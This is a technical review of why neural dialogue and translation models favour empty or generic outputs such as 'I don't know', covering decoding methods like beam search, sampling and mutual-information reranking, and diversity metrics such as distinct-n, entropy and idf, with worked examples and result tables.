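Guanaco would return an empty reply in roughly 1 of every 400,000 random samples, yet the empty reply was its mode, the single most probable reply, for 1 prompt in 13. Instruction training made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

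The mode was most often empty for open-ended prompts. The prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. When the prompt asked Alpaca to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When the prompt asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, the mode was empty. There is essentially one correct way to recite a text, whereas a paragraph about a university could be written in a huge number of ways. Length doesn't explain the difference, since many good paragraphs would be shorter than 151 tokens.

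To check this, Yoshida drew five samples for each prompt and used their average log-probability to estimate the entropy. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the most probable output was empty only when the estimated entropy was fairly high. For LLaMA, this also happened at low entropy, perhaps because stopping immediately is sometimes correct in its web training text.

Longer source texts have more good translations, so each one tends to get a smaller share of the probability. MarianMT gave the empty output nearly the same probability for short and long sources (about 10 and 9 in 100,000), but the empty output was more often the most probable one for long sources. To keep it from becoming the most probable output, its probability would have to fall exponentially with source length.

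The instruction models also had most probable replies that were bad but not empty. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's was a placeholder tag for "no output", which appears only 28 times in its 52,000 training examples. Guanaco's was sometimes a phrase from the prompt. When Yoshida blocked the empty reply and searched LLaMA again, 17.2 per cent of the most probable replies were a single LaTeX formatting command, and others repeated the prompt.

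### Modes of a fixed length

For the translation and story models, Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a given length. This search is much slower because it can discard fewer partial outputs, so they only searched lengths up to 12 tokens.

| Required length | Log-probability | What the most probable translation reports |
|---|---|---|
| any | −7.91 | nothing (empty) |
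| 4 | −9.22 | four deaths, with no full stop |
| 6 | −9.77 | four deaths, as a complete sentence |
| 8 | −10.37 | the deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | the deaths, the country and the bomb |
| 12 | −9.60 | all of these and the tourist area |

The 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people.", is good, but its probability is only about 1 in 15,000, against 1 in 2,700 for the empty translation. For 20 randomly chosen sources, the fixed-length translations were mostly grammatical and never repetitive, but many left out part of the source because 12 tokens were too few. All 30 endings in a random sample from the story model were grammatical and relevant.

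Fixing the length did less to reduce genericness. In one story, Sarah loved the night sky and her father bought her a telescope. The human ending, "Sarah loved her new telescope.", had a log-probability of −8.59. The most probable non-empty ending that the search found was "Sarah never looked back." at −7.97, a stock phrase that could end many stories. Averaging the log-probability per token would instead have favoured the longest ending, "Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky."

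Yoshida and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the most probable output that has some desired property, such as being a real attempt at an answer. By Bayes' rule, the score of a partial output y₁…y_t becomes

log p(y₁…y_t | x) + log p(the finished output has the property | x, y₁…y_t).

A small classifier estimates the second term at each step of a beam search. On 248 prompts, human raters preferred LLaMA's output with this guidance 55.0 per cent of the time, preferred ordinary beam search 30.5 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. However, the classifier was trained on a separate reward model's ratings, so it may have steered the search towards better answers in general as well as away from empty ones.

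### Dull output from a translation system

Wei and colleagues suspected that chatbots were dull because a message can have many unrelated replies, and they tried to create the same condition in translation. They randomly reassigned some of the German sentences in their English–German training data to different English ones. Each English sentence still had one German partner, but because the reassigned partners were drawn at random from the whole collection, the network learned that almost any German sentence might follow.

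The table gives their results. The last column is the entropy of the words the system used, which is lower when a system uses a narrower range of words.

| Share of pairs shuffled | BLEU | Length, % of reference | Entropy of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| 25% | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| 75% | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 74.0 | 4.46 |

The translations became shorter and drew on fewer and more common words as the share of shuffled pairs rose. The chatbot showed the same pattern, with replies 81.3 per cent as long as the human ones. But the effect on the translations was small until nearly all the pairs were random, and the chatbot's figure falls between the results for 75 and 100 per cent shuffled pairs. At 100 per cent, the source sentence carries no information about the target, whereas replies in conversation do depend on the message.

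One of Wei and colleagues' measurements didn't fit. They used a linear regression to predict how many words the network had written from its internal state. The R² was 0.87 for the translation system and 0.17 for the chatbot. Shuffling 25 to 75 per cent of the translation pairs lowered the translation figure to between 0.62 and 0.72, but with every pair shuffled it rose back to 0.85. They had no good explanation for this, and describe the many possible replies as one cause of dullness among others.

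In another experiment, as the thesis recounts, Riley and Chiang (2022) trained translation systems on sources with some of the words removed, which is closer to conversation. When little of the source was left, beam search gave outputs that were too short, and greedy decoding gave long, repetitive ones. Both faults became milder as they restored more of the source.

### Choosing words and ordering them

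Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the preference for generic replies mathematically. Write S(y) for the set of words in a reply y, ignoring their order. The probability of the reply then splits into choosing the words and putting them in order:

log p(y|x) = log p(S(y)|x) + log p(y|S(y), x).

Suppose that a message has K good replies in the training data and that the words in each are independent of one another. The training score is best when each word's probability matches its frequency across all K replies. For example, replies to a message about the film *Metropolis* mention the art, the director and the book that someone thinks the film is based on, but the words that recur are ones like "film", "is" and "I". A system that picks the most probable words will therefore pick these common ones. A word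 that appears in only one reply also gets a probability of at most about 1/K, so messages with more possible replies are harder to learn.

For word order, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|S(y), x) = p(y|S(y)) × p(x|y) / p(x|S(y)).

Wu and colleagues assume that each specific reply could follow K different messages, so p(x|y) = 1/K, and that a generic reply follows so many messages that p(x|y) is close to zero. With these assumptions the expression becomes approximately

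p(y|S(y)) / (p(y|S(y)) + Kε),

where ε is a small remainder from all the other replies that the same words could form. The message x has dropped out. Training can increase this quantity by increasing p(y|S(y)), which measures only whether the words are in a natural order, so the system learns to write fluent sentences that have little to do with the message.

This derivation is suggestive but not conclusive. If ε is much smaller than p(y|S(y)), the expression is close to 1 and there is almost nothing left to learn about order. Wu and colleagues don't estimate ε. Their training data, about 6 million message–reply pairs from the Chinese social network Douban, had only one recorded reply for 70 per cent of messages, so K could be large only if the network treated similar messages as the same.

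To correct this, they changed the training by also drawing a random reply from the dataset for each message and adding a penalty whenever the real reply wasn't more probable than the random one by a set margin. Generic replies are common, so they were often drawn as the random reply, and the penalty lowered their probability. Three annotators then graded replies to 100 messages.

| System | Unusable | Usable, including generic | Relevant and informative |
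|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Direct model, mutual-information reranking | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% |
| New training | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% |
| New training, mutual-information reranking | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training, not the search for a reply, causes generic replies. However, their comparison put reranking at a disadvantage because their beam width of 10, against Li and colleagues' 200, left few candidates to rerank. About half of every system's replies were also unusable, so irrelevance was a bigger problem than blandness.

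### Bad data, a bad model or the wrong question

Bad data can't be the whole explanation, because Shi, Xiao and Knight's German–English training data had no empty translations and the most probable translation was still often empty. Yoshida replies in a thesis that truncated translations can have the same effect. In one Europarl pair, the English for "Und der Liedtext geht weiter:" ("And the lyrics continue:") is just "And". Someone who had seen many such pairs might reasonably expect an empty translation now and then, even if a filter had removed all the empty ones. But Yoshida accepts that the story model's empty endings were a fault of the model, because the story data were much cleaner, and suggests that fine-tuning hadn't fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about when a text ends.

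Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, review three other explanations that lie in the model or its use: too little randomness, a poor objective, and too weak an influence of the message on the reply. They add a fourth, overconfidence. In a model they trained, the probability of the top token kept rising through the reply, which ended in repetitive or irrelevant text. They plotted this for only one message, and they proposed label smoothing as a possible remedy without testing it. Later work on translation showed that label smoothing makes the most probable output shorter, so it could make replies less generic but even shorter. Another cause of this kind is explaining away, in which a highly predictable beginning of the reply leads the model to ignore the message.

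Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers were blaming models for problems caused by poor decoding. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. For English and German news, the distinct translations in each set of samples together held only 7 to 9 per cent of the total probability on average, and for more than 40 per cent of sentences all 1,000 samples were different. The samples included the beam search output for just under half the news sentences, and for only 5 to 8 per cent of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences. For sentences where the empty string was sampled at all, it appeared about once in 1,000 samples.

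The samples also resembled human translations in length and in the words they used, while beam search output was usually shorter. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary", and that its faults are weak evidence of how well the model has learned.

A better rule, in their view, uses the whole distribution. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate h with the highest value of

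Σ_y p(y|x) × u(y, h),

where u(y, h) measures how similar h is to another possible output y. As *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes, choosing the mode is the special case in which u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In that case "almost the same translation" earns nothing.

Suppose a translation model gives the empty string 5 per cent of the probability, 100 translations share the other 95 per cent equally, and any two translations have a similarity of 0.5. If each output is scored by its expected similarity to an output sampled from the model, the empty string scores only 0.05, although it is the mode, while each translation scores about 0.48. This method may not work in chat. If 1,000 good replies had nothing in common, each would score only its own probability, about 0.001, while "I don't know" would score 0.01, so the method would return the mode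 again.

With 30 samples per sentence, the method beat beam search when translating English into Nepali and Sinhala but did worse on German news. From German to English, it scored 37.3 on METEOR, an overlap measure like BLEU, while beam search scored 39.4.

Yoshida agrees that a model's mode is a poor test of what it has learned, but disagrees about why. The best 12-token translation of the Thai headline was good even though it also had a very low probability, so a low probability doesn't make an output bad. The mode is bad when some low-entropy alternative happens to have a higher probability than any good output.

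The splitting of probability among many possible replies is the most basic of these causes, since it needs no error in the data or the model. Errors that give "I don't know" extra probability add to its lead. Probability is also a weak guide when a question has a single right answer. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared eight decoding methods on 14 recent models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using six benchmarks. Tuning a method to produce more probable answers didn't produce more correct ones, and the methods with the most probable answers weren't consistently the most accurate.

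### What sampling hides and what harms it

Sampling rarely returns a bad mode whose probability is tiny, even though it is the most probable reply. The bad mode is still there, and a thorough enough search will find it. Sampling also returns generic replies as often as the model's probabilities imply, so samples from a perfect model of film dialogue would include "I don't know" about as often as film characters say it.

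Sampling has its own weakness, because it reproduces what Yoshida and colleagues call high-entropy noise in the data. If each word in a collection of good 100-word stories had a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled, a perfect model's samples would average ten mistakes, and only about 1 in 38,000 would have none. The mode, or single most probable text, would have no mistakes, because at each word the correct spelling is more probable than any particular error.

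Both kinds of noise can occur together. The thesis compares this to predicting the next frame on a television with a faulty cable, which adds speckles to every picture and turns one frame in 1,000 completely black. A sampled frame will nearly always have speckles, but the most probable frame is black whenever the next picture could be any of more than 1,000 equally likely ones.

Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search with GPT-2 produced repetitive text, and that the words people write have much lower and more variable probabilities than the words beam search picks. They argued that people don't try to write the most probable sentence. In 2019 they introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling. It excludes the least probable tokens to reduce high-entropy noise.

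Two years later, Hugh Zhang and three co-authors collected ratings of GPT-2 samples and found that quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell. They also found that temperature, top-p (nucleus) sampling and a related method did about equally well when their settings gave output of similar entropy, except at very low entropy, where top-p was better.

These adjustments make unlikely words rarer, but they can also make generic replies more common again. In the first example, "I don't know" has a probability of 1 per cent and the 1,000 specific replies share the rest. If each reply is a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "I don't know" to about 9 per cent. A temperature of 0.2 raises it to about 99 per cent.

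## How short and generic output is measured

Researchers usually measure how short or generic a system's replies are with one or two numbers computed over a whole set of replies. Most are easy to compute because they require only word counts, but a system can score better on many of them while its replies get worse.

Two invented sets of replies to the same four messages show how the measures work. The messages are "What are you doing?", "What is your name?", "How old are you?" and "Where are the keys?"

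| Dull replies | Varied replies |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | Fixing the tap in the kitchen. |
| I don't know. | My name is Robert. |
| I'm not sure. | I turned thirty in May. |
| I don't know. | They are in the blue jacket. |

The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation and treat "don't" and "I'm" as single words.

### Length and empty outputs

Mean length is the total number of words divided by the number of replies, which is 12/4 = 3.0 for the dull set and 21/4 = 5.25 for the varied set. The length ratio is the total number of words in the outputs divided by the total in the human references. If the varied replies were the references, the dull set's ratio would be 12/21, or about 0.57.

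Averages can hide empty outputs. If half of a system's translations are empty and the rest are twice as long as they should be, the length ratio is exactly 1. The share of outputs that are empty would reveal this problem, but it doesn't count translations that stop after two words.

None of these measures detects a generic reply. "I don't know what you are talking about" has eight words, more than any of the varied replies. In conversation a low ratio may also be harmless, since "Thirty." is a good answer to "How old are you?"

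### Counting different words

Li and colleagues measured variety with two scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Distinct-1 is the number of different words across all the replies divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the same total.

| Score | Dull replies | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 17/21 = 0.81 |
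| Distinct-2 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 16/21 = 0.76 |

Some researchers instead divide the number of different pairs by the total number of pairs, which would turn 0.33 and 0.76 into 0.50 and 0.94. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

Both scores fall as the sample grows, because a longer text reuses more of its words. Psychologists had this problem in the 1940s when they scored children's speech, as children who said more got lower scores. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in film subtitles, where distinct-1 dropped sharply as the sentences got longer.

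A program that picks every word at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, with equal chances, is as varied as any source can be. Its expected distinct-1 is 0.98 for a sample of 1,000 words, 0.85 for 10,000 and 0.29 for 100,000. Liu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of different words that such a program would produce:

corrected score = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The random program now scores about 1 at any length.

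The correction was tested against people's ratings of how varied the replies from ten dialogue systems were. On a set of everyday conversations, the corrected score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles the gap was much smaller, with 0.65 for the corrected score and 0.62 for distinct-1. Ten systems is a small sample for a correlation. On Twitter data, even the corrected score fell for longer texts.

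The correction does not penalize nonsense, so the random program gets close to the best possible score even though it writes only gibberish. Real systems show a milder form of this problem. In Li and colleagues' Twitter comparison, an older statistical system had a distinct-1 of 0.098, nearly twice the 0.051 of their reranked chatbot, but human judges preferred the chatbot's replies.

### Entropy and rank-frequency curves

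Distinct-n doesn't depend on how evenly a system uses its words. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, a 2018 paper, gives the example of a text with 100 words, all of them either A or B. Distinct-1 is 0.02 whether each word occurs 50 times or A occurs once and B 99 times. The paper proposes an entropy score instead:

Ent-n = −Σ_w f(w) log f(w),

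where f(w) is the share of all n-word sequences that are the sequence w. The even text scores 0.69 and the lopsided one 0.06. For single words, the dull set of replies scores 1.66 and the varied set 2.73.

Entropy also depends on sample size, but in the opposite direction. The dull set has only twelve words, so its entropy can be at most log 12, or 2.48. It could not match the varied set's 2.73, however good its replies were.

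A rank-frequency curve shows the whole distribution of word frequencies. It plots each word's frequency against its rank, from most to least common, with both axes logarithmic. Human text gives roughly a straight line with a slope near −1, a regularity known as Zipf's law. A steeper line means that common words take up more of the text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ten most common make up 30 per cent of the text if the slope is −1, and 51 per cent if it is −1.2. Word order has no effect on the curve.

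### Rare words as a sign of specificity

Inverse document frequency, or idf, scores how rare a word is:

idf(w) = log(number of sentences / number of sentences that contain w).

Inverse document frequency (idf) is higher for words that appear in fewer replies. If one reply in 20 contains "know", the word's idf is 3.0. If one in 10,000 contains "Robert", that word's idf is 9.2. *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (2016) defines the specificity of a reply as the mean idf of its words. Another version uses only the idf of the rarest word, on the assumption that one rare word is enough to make a reply specific.

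*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) rescaled idf to run from 0 to 100 per cent and used it to steer a chatbot towards rarer words. When someone mentioned studying law, the unsteered reply, "That sounds like a lot of fun!", scored 17.1 per cent. With the strongest steering, the chatbot produced a string of unrelated words from several languages, which scored 71.9 per cent.

Rarity is also only part of what makes a sentence specific. Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Linguistically-Informed Specificity and Semantic Plausibility for Dialogue Generation*, used a scorer for level of detail, based on pairs of sentences in which one spells out the other. Chatbots steered with this scorer gave more informative and relevant replies than chatbots steered by word frequency. But forcing replies to be specific also produced implausible ones. About a third of the 200 replies they inspected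 were implausible even when read without the message, such as "my mom was a social worker, he was an osteopath".

Idf depends only on the reply, so "My name is Robert." gets the same score whether the question was "What is your name?" or "How old are you?"

### How much a few replies take up

The most direct test for a stock reply is to count whole replies. Sort the different replies by how often they occur, with counts n₁, n₂ and so on, and compute

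top-k share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k) / (number of replies).

Li and colleagues found that four strings made up 32 per cent of their direct model's replies on film dialogue. Two began with "I don't know", another dismissed something as a bad idea, and the last was "Oh my god". People also repeat themselves, so such a figure needs a comparison with human text. In the model's training subtitles, fewer than one sentence in 200 contained "I don't know".

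The top-k share cannot fall below k divided by the number of replies. With four replies in each invented set, the top-4 share is therefore 100 per cent for both, while the top-1 share is 75 per cent for the dull set and 25 per cent for the varied one. The measure also misses paraphrases, because it counts "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" as different replies. When Li and colleagues added a technique meant to make candidate replies differ, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not.

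Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, measured the probabilities a chatbot assigns to given replies instead of examining the replies it generates. For each message in the training data, they compared the average log-probability per token of the real reply with that of "I don't know." In one chatbot, "I don't know." scored higher for 71.5 per cent of messages, even though the chatbot was trained on the real replies. A search for better training settings cut this to 4.7 per cent. But people rated the improved chatbot's replies only slightly more interesting, at 2.7 out of 5 compared with 2.6, while human replies got 4.0. The test also covers only the stock phrase the researcher picks, so a chatbot that favoured "I'm not sure" could pass it.

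### Where human word choices rank

A language model can also help compare human and machine vocabulary. At each position in a human-written text, the model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable, and the researcher records the rank of the token the person chose.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, did this with five open models on English fiction, Wikipedia articles and news. The median rank was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, because a few choices ranked very low. They then counted how many human choices a sampler could never make:

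exclusion rate = (human tokens outside the set that the sampler keeps) / (all human tokens).

They tested top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens.

| Cut-off | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

Garcés Arias and colleagues put the share of human choices that samplers exclude at 8 to 18 per cent, but at the looser cut-off of p = 0.95 the share is less than half the lower figure. A sampler with p = 0.9 discards up to 10 per cent of the probability, so it would exclude some human choices even if the model matched human writing perfectly. Across the samplers they tested, the excluded share closely matched the discarded probability. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on the cut-off and is weak evidence of a gap between models and people.

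Dullness may depend more on which kinds of words the cut-offs remove. In a separate test on three GPT-2 models, a cut-off of k = 10 excluded 42.4 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12.0 per cent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, compared human token choices with those of standard samplers, using Qwen3-8B and about 100,000 choices in Wikipedia text. The samplers chose the two top-ranked tokens much more often than people did, and people more often chose tokens ranked 3 to 12 or lower. Neither study used chat replies, where word choice may differ.

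### Mutual information between messages and replies

Except for the test with "I don't know.", the measures so far do not depend on which message a reply answers. Pointwise mutual information, log p(y|x) − log p(y) for a message x and reply y, does depend on this. Its average over message–reply pairs is the mutual information, which is zero if a system gives the same reply to every message.

Suppose the two invented systems always answer a given message in the same way, and the four messages are equally common. Each varied reply then has p(y|x) = 1 and p(y) = 1/4, which gives log 4, or 1.39. In the dull set, "I don't know." follows three of the four messages and gets log(4/3), or 0.29, while "I'm not sure." gets 1.39, so the average is 0.56. A high value doesn't mean the replies make sense. If the varied system swapped its answers and replied "My name is Robert." to "How old are you?", it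 would still score 1.39.

For real systems, p(y) is hard to estimate because it is an average over every message that someone might send. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compared two approximations on 26 models and 9,691 prompt–reply pairs. One uses the reply's probability after an empty prompt, and the other averages its probability after ten prompts taken from other pairs. Across models, the resulting estimates of mutual information had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69, so the choice of approximation can change which model scores higher. The pairs came from an existing dataset, so these estimates measure how strongly each model links a given prompt and reply, not how generic its own replies are.

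In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) asked language models to estimate p(y|x) and p(y). For p(y|x), they showed the model an input, a few possible answers and an "other" option, and asked it to divide the probability among the options. For p(y), they used a separate prompt with a few examples from the data. They then subtracted log p(y) from log p(y|x).

They checked the estimates against values from human responses. In a word-association test, for example, 94 per cent of people who saw "shove" answered "push", which makes up only 0.05 per cent of all answers. The pointwise mutual information is log(0.94/0.0005), or 7.54. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best methods reached these rank correlations with the human values:

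| Data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.71 |
| Emotion labels for Reddit comments | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 |

The word-association result is less impressive than it looks, because ranking the pairs by the true rarity of the answer alone would give a correlation of 0.86. The model's weak point was estimating p(y), how common an answer is. When Woodrow and Piech replaced its estimates with the true values, the correlation for one method rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Estimating p(y) should be even harder for a whole chat reply, since the probability is tiny and there are no human counts to check it against.

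They also tried the method on teachers' summaries of what 100 programming students understood. Given a student's code, it scored the teacher's summary above a generic one in 88.0 per cent of comparisons. An existing mutual-information score, which used the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did so in only 27.3 per cent. A measure built on token probabilities can therefore have the same bias towards generic text that it is supposed to detect.

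### Three faults with the same score

Wu and colleagues noted that the stock replies in conversation data use very common words and answer many different messages. A system can have either fault without the other. A third fault, giving nearly the same reply each time to the same message, appears only when someone sends that message several times. The invented systems below each have one of these faults, and all have a distinct-1 of 0.50.

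| Fault | Four replies | Top-1 share | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply to many messages | "Ask Robert tomorrow." (twice), "Check the garage." (twice) | 50% | many |
| Similar replies to one message | "Check the garage.", "Try the garage.", "Maybe the garage.", "Probably the garage." | 25% | some |
| Dull vocabulary | "I think so.", "I did it.", "I think not.", "So did I." | 25% | few |

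The top-k share and mutual information detect the reuse of one reply for many messages. Idf, entropy, rank-frequency curves and token ranks are better suited to detecting dull vocabulary, provided the output is compared with human replies to similar messages. The comparison is needed because a reply made of common words may be the right one, such as "I did it." in answer to "Who broke this?"

A researcher has to sample several replies to the same message and compare them to find out whether they are similar. Self-BLEU does this by computing the BLEU overlap between the replies. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies, so 1,000 replies require 499,500 comparisons. When replies to many messages are pooled, distinct-n can be high even if the replies to each message are similar, because the messages themselves differ. Variety among replies to one message can also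 be superficial. Jiang and de Rijke point out that adding a random variable to a chatbot makes its replies more diverse without improving the underlying model.

### When people have to judge

Word counts don't measure whether a reply makes sense or fits its message, so people need to judge the replies before a gain in diversity counts as an improvement. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) had people label each reply as sensible or not, and as specific or not. The two labels separate faults that a single rating would mix. The paper's GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". When it was asked whether someone looked nerdy, its reply counted as sensible but not specific.

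Separate ratings also show trade-offs. Khayrallah and Sedoc trained another version of their chatbot on data without the most generic exchanges. After tuning, its replies were rated more interesting than those of the tuned chatbot trained on the full data (3.3 against 2.7) but less coherent (3.1 against 3.8). The instructions given to judges also affect the results. Li and colleagues told theirs to prefer the more specific of two replies, which favours any method that reduces genericness.

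Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings, at least for stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by language models. They compared these ratings with seven automatic scores, including perplexity (which is higher for less predictable text) and Liu and colleagues' corrected distinct-1. Most correlations between the ratings and the scores were between −0.2 and 0.2.

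A language model used as the judge did little better. People rated the human-written and machine-written stories about equally creative, but the model gave every machine-written story the top mark. On the human-written stories, its agreement with people was 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for creativity, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.31, for how elaborate a story was, which partly reflects its length.

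## Reranking by mutual information

"I don't know" scores well as an answer to "What is your name?" partly because people say it so often, whatever the question. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing a reply's probability given the message with its probability without the message, and favouring the replies whose probability the message raised most. They called this maximum mutual information (MMI), a name from speech recognition, where researchers had used the same objective since the 1980s.

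### The objective and its weight

The objective starts from p(x, y), the probability that message x and reply y occur together as an exchange:

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))].

If the reply had nothing to do with the message, p(x, y) would equal p(x) × p(y) and the expression would be zero. By the chain rule, p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x), so p(x) cancels. This leaves the pointwise mutual information,

log p(y|x) − log p(y).

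The second term, log p(y), is the prior, which comes from a language model that gets no message. Li and colleagues put a weight λ on the prior:

score(y) = log p(y|x) − λ log p(y).

With λ = 0, this is direct decoding. A log-probability is negative, so subtracting it raises the score, most of all for replies that are rare in general.

For "What is your name?", the direct model scored "I don't know." at −0.91 per token and "My name is Robert." at −1.55. The paper gives no priors for these replies, so this example uses invented values of −1.0 for "I don't know." and −2.6 for "My name is Robert."

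| λ | "I don't know." | "My name is Robert." |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| 0.2 | −0.71 | −1.03 |
| 0.4 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.05 |

When λ passes 0.4, the top-ranked reply changes from "I don't know." to "My name is Robert." At λ = 1, each score is the mutual information per token. Given the question, each token of "I don't know." is about 1.1 times as probable as without it, and each token of "My name is Robert." is about 2.9 times as probable.

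### Guessing the message from the reply

Bayes' rule gives the prior in another form:

log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y).

Putting this into the weighted score gives

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can't affect the choice. What remains is

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y).

A reverse model estimates p(x|y), the probability of the message given the reply. This probability is low for a generic reply such as "I don't know", which could follow almost any message and so gives little help in guessing which one it answered.

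A made-up count shows that the two forms agree. Suppose a collection of 10,000 exchanges contains "What is your name?" 100 times, so that p(x) is 0.01, and three of the replies have these counts:

| Reply | After this question | In the whole collection | p(y\|x) | p(y) | p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 10 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| My name is Robert. | 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.50 |
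| Blue! | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

The question "What is your name?" doubles the probability of the reply "I don't know.", from 0.05 to 0.10, and that reply doubles the probability of the question, from 0.01 to 0.02. For "My name is Robert.", both probabilities rise 50-fold. In either form of the score, "My name is Robert." overtakes "I don't know." when λ exceeds one third.

"Blue!" shows why λ should not be too large. It occurs only once, so it identifies its question perfectly and has the highest mutual information of the three, and it ranks first once λ passes one half. This can happen in practice. In one of the lists that Li and colleagues published, "Blue!" is the top answer to "What is your name?", followed by "Peter.", "Tyler." and "Daniel.", with "My name is Robert." in sixth place. For "How old are you?", "Long." is third, after "Twenty-eight." and "Twenty-four."

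The two forms are equivalent only if the probabilities are consistent. In practice, the direct model, the reverse model and the prior are separate networks with separate errors, so the two forms can lead to different replies. Li and colleagues therefore built and tested a method for each. They trained every network in the usual way and used mutual information only when choosing replies, which let them change λ without retraining.

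### Subtracting the prior during decoding

A language model can compute the prior one token at a time, so beam search can subtract it at every step. When Li and colleagues did this over the whole reply, they got ungrammatical text, because the prior is high for any fluent phrase, not just generic ones.

In theory, a λ below 1 should prevent this. If the direct model and the prior give a token the same probability, its score is (1 − λ) times its log-probability, so more probable tokens still score higher. But an unlikely token can outscore a likely one if the prior gives it a much lower probability than the direct model does. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the correct next word has a probability of 0.6 under both models, so it scores about −0.26. A wrong word with a probability of 0.02 under the direct model and 0.0001 under the prior scores about 0.69, so the search ranks it higher.

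Li and colleagues solved this by penalising only the first few tokens. With a cut-off of c tokens, and a reward r for each of the reply's T tokens, the score is

log p(y|x) − λ [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(y_c|y₁, …, y_{c−1})] + rT.

They chose this because the first words of a reply largely determine the rest, so penalizing them increases variety the most. The message also has less influence on each new word as the reply grows, which leaves later words more exposed to the penalty. Consistent with this, the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in long replies. A penalty that faded out gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

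### Reranking with a reverse model

The reverse model can't guide the search in this way, because it needs the complete reply before it can compute p(x|y). Li and colleagues used it to rerank instead:

1. Train a reverse model with the same design as the direct model, on the same data with messages and replies swapped.
2. Run beam search with the direct model and a beam of 200, and keep every finished reply as a candidate.
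3. Score each candidate by log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) + rT, and return the one with the highest score.

The direct model's score has a weight of 1 here instead of 1 − λ, which only changes the scale of λ. For both methods, λ and r were chosen to give the best BLEU on a separate development set. Reranking is less likely than subtraction to produce ungrammatical replies, because its candidates come from ordinary beam search and are usually well formed.

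### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

For the Twitter test, Li and colleagues trained on 23 million conversation snippets and tested on 2,114. They compared their methods with two older statistical systems trained on 50 million examples. Distinct-2, described in the previous section, measures the variety of word pairs.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
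| Direct model, greedy choice | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Subtracting the prior | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Reranking with a reverse model | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Statistical system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Statistical system with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

Reranking raised BLEU by 21 per cent over direct decoding with the same beam, and distinct-2 was about two and a half times as high. Part of that gain did not require reranking, since greedy decoding also beat the wide beam, presumably because it missed some of the most probable replies. The test set also helped the new methods a little, because its conversations were chosen partly for how interesting the replies were, which puts systems that give dull replies at a disadvantage.

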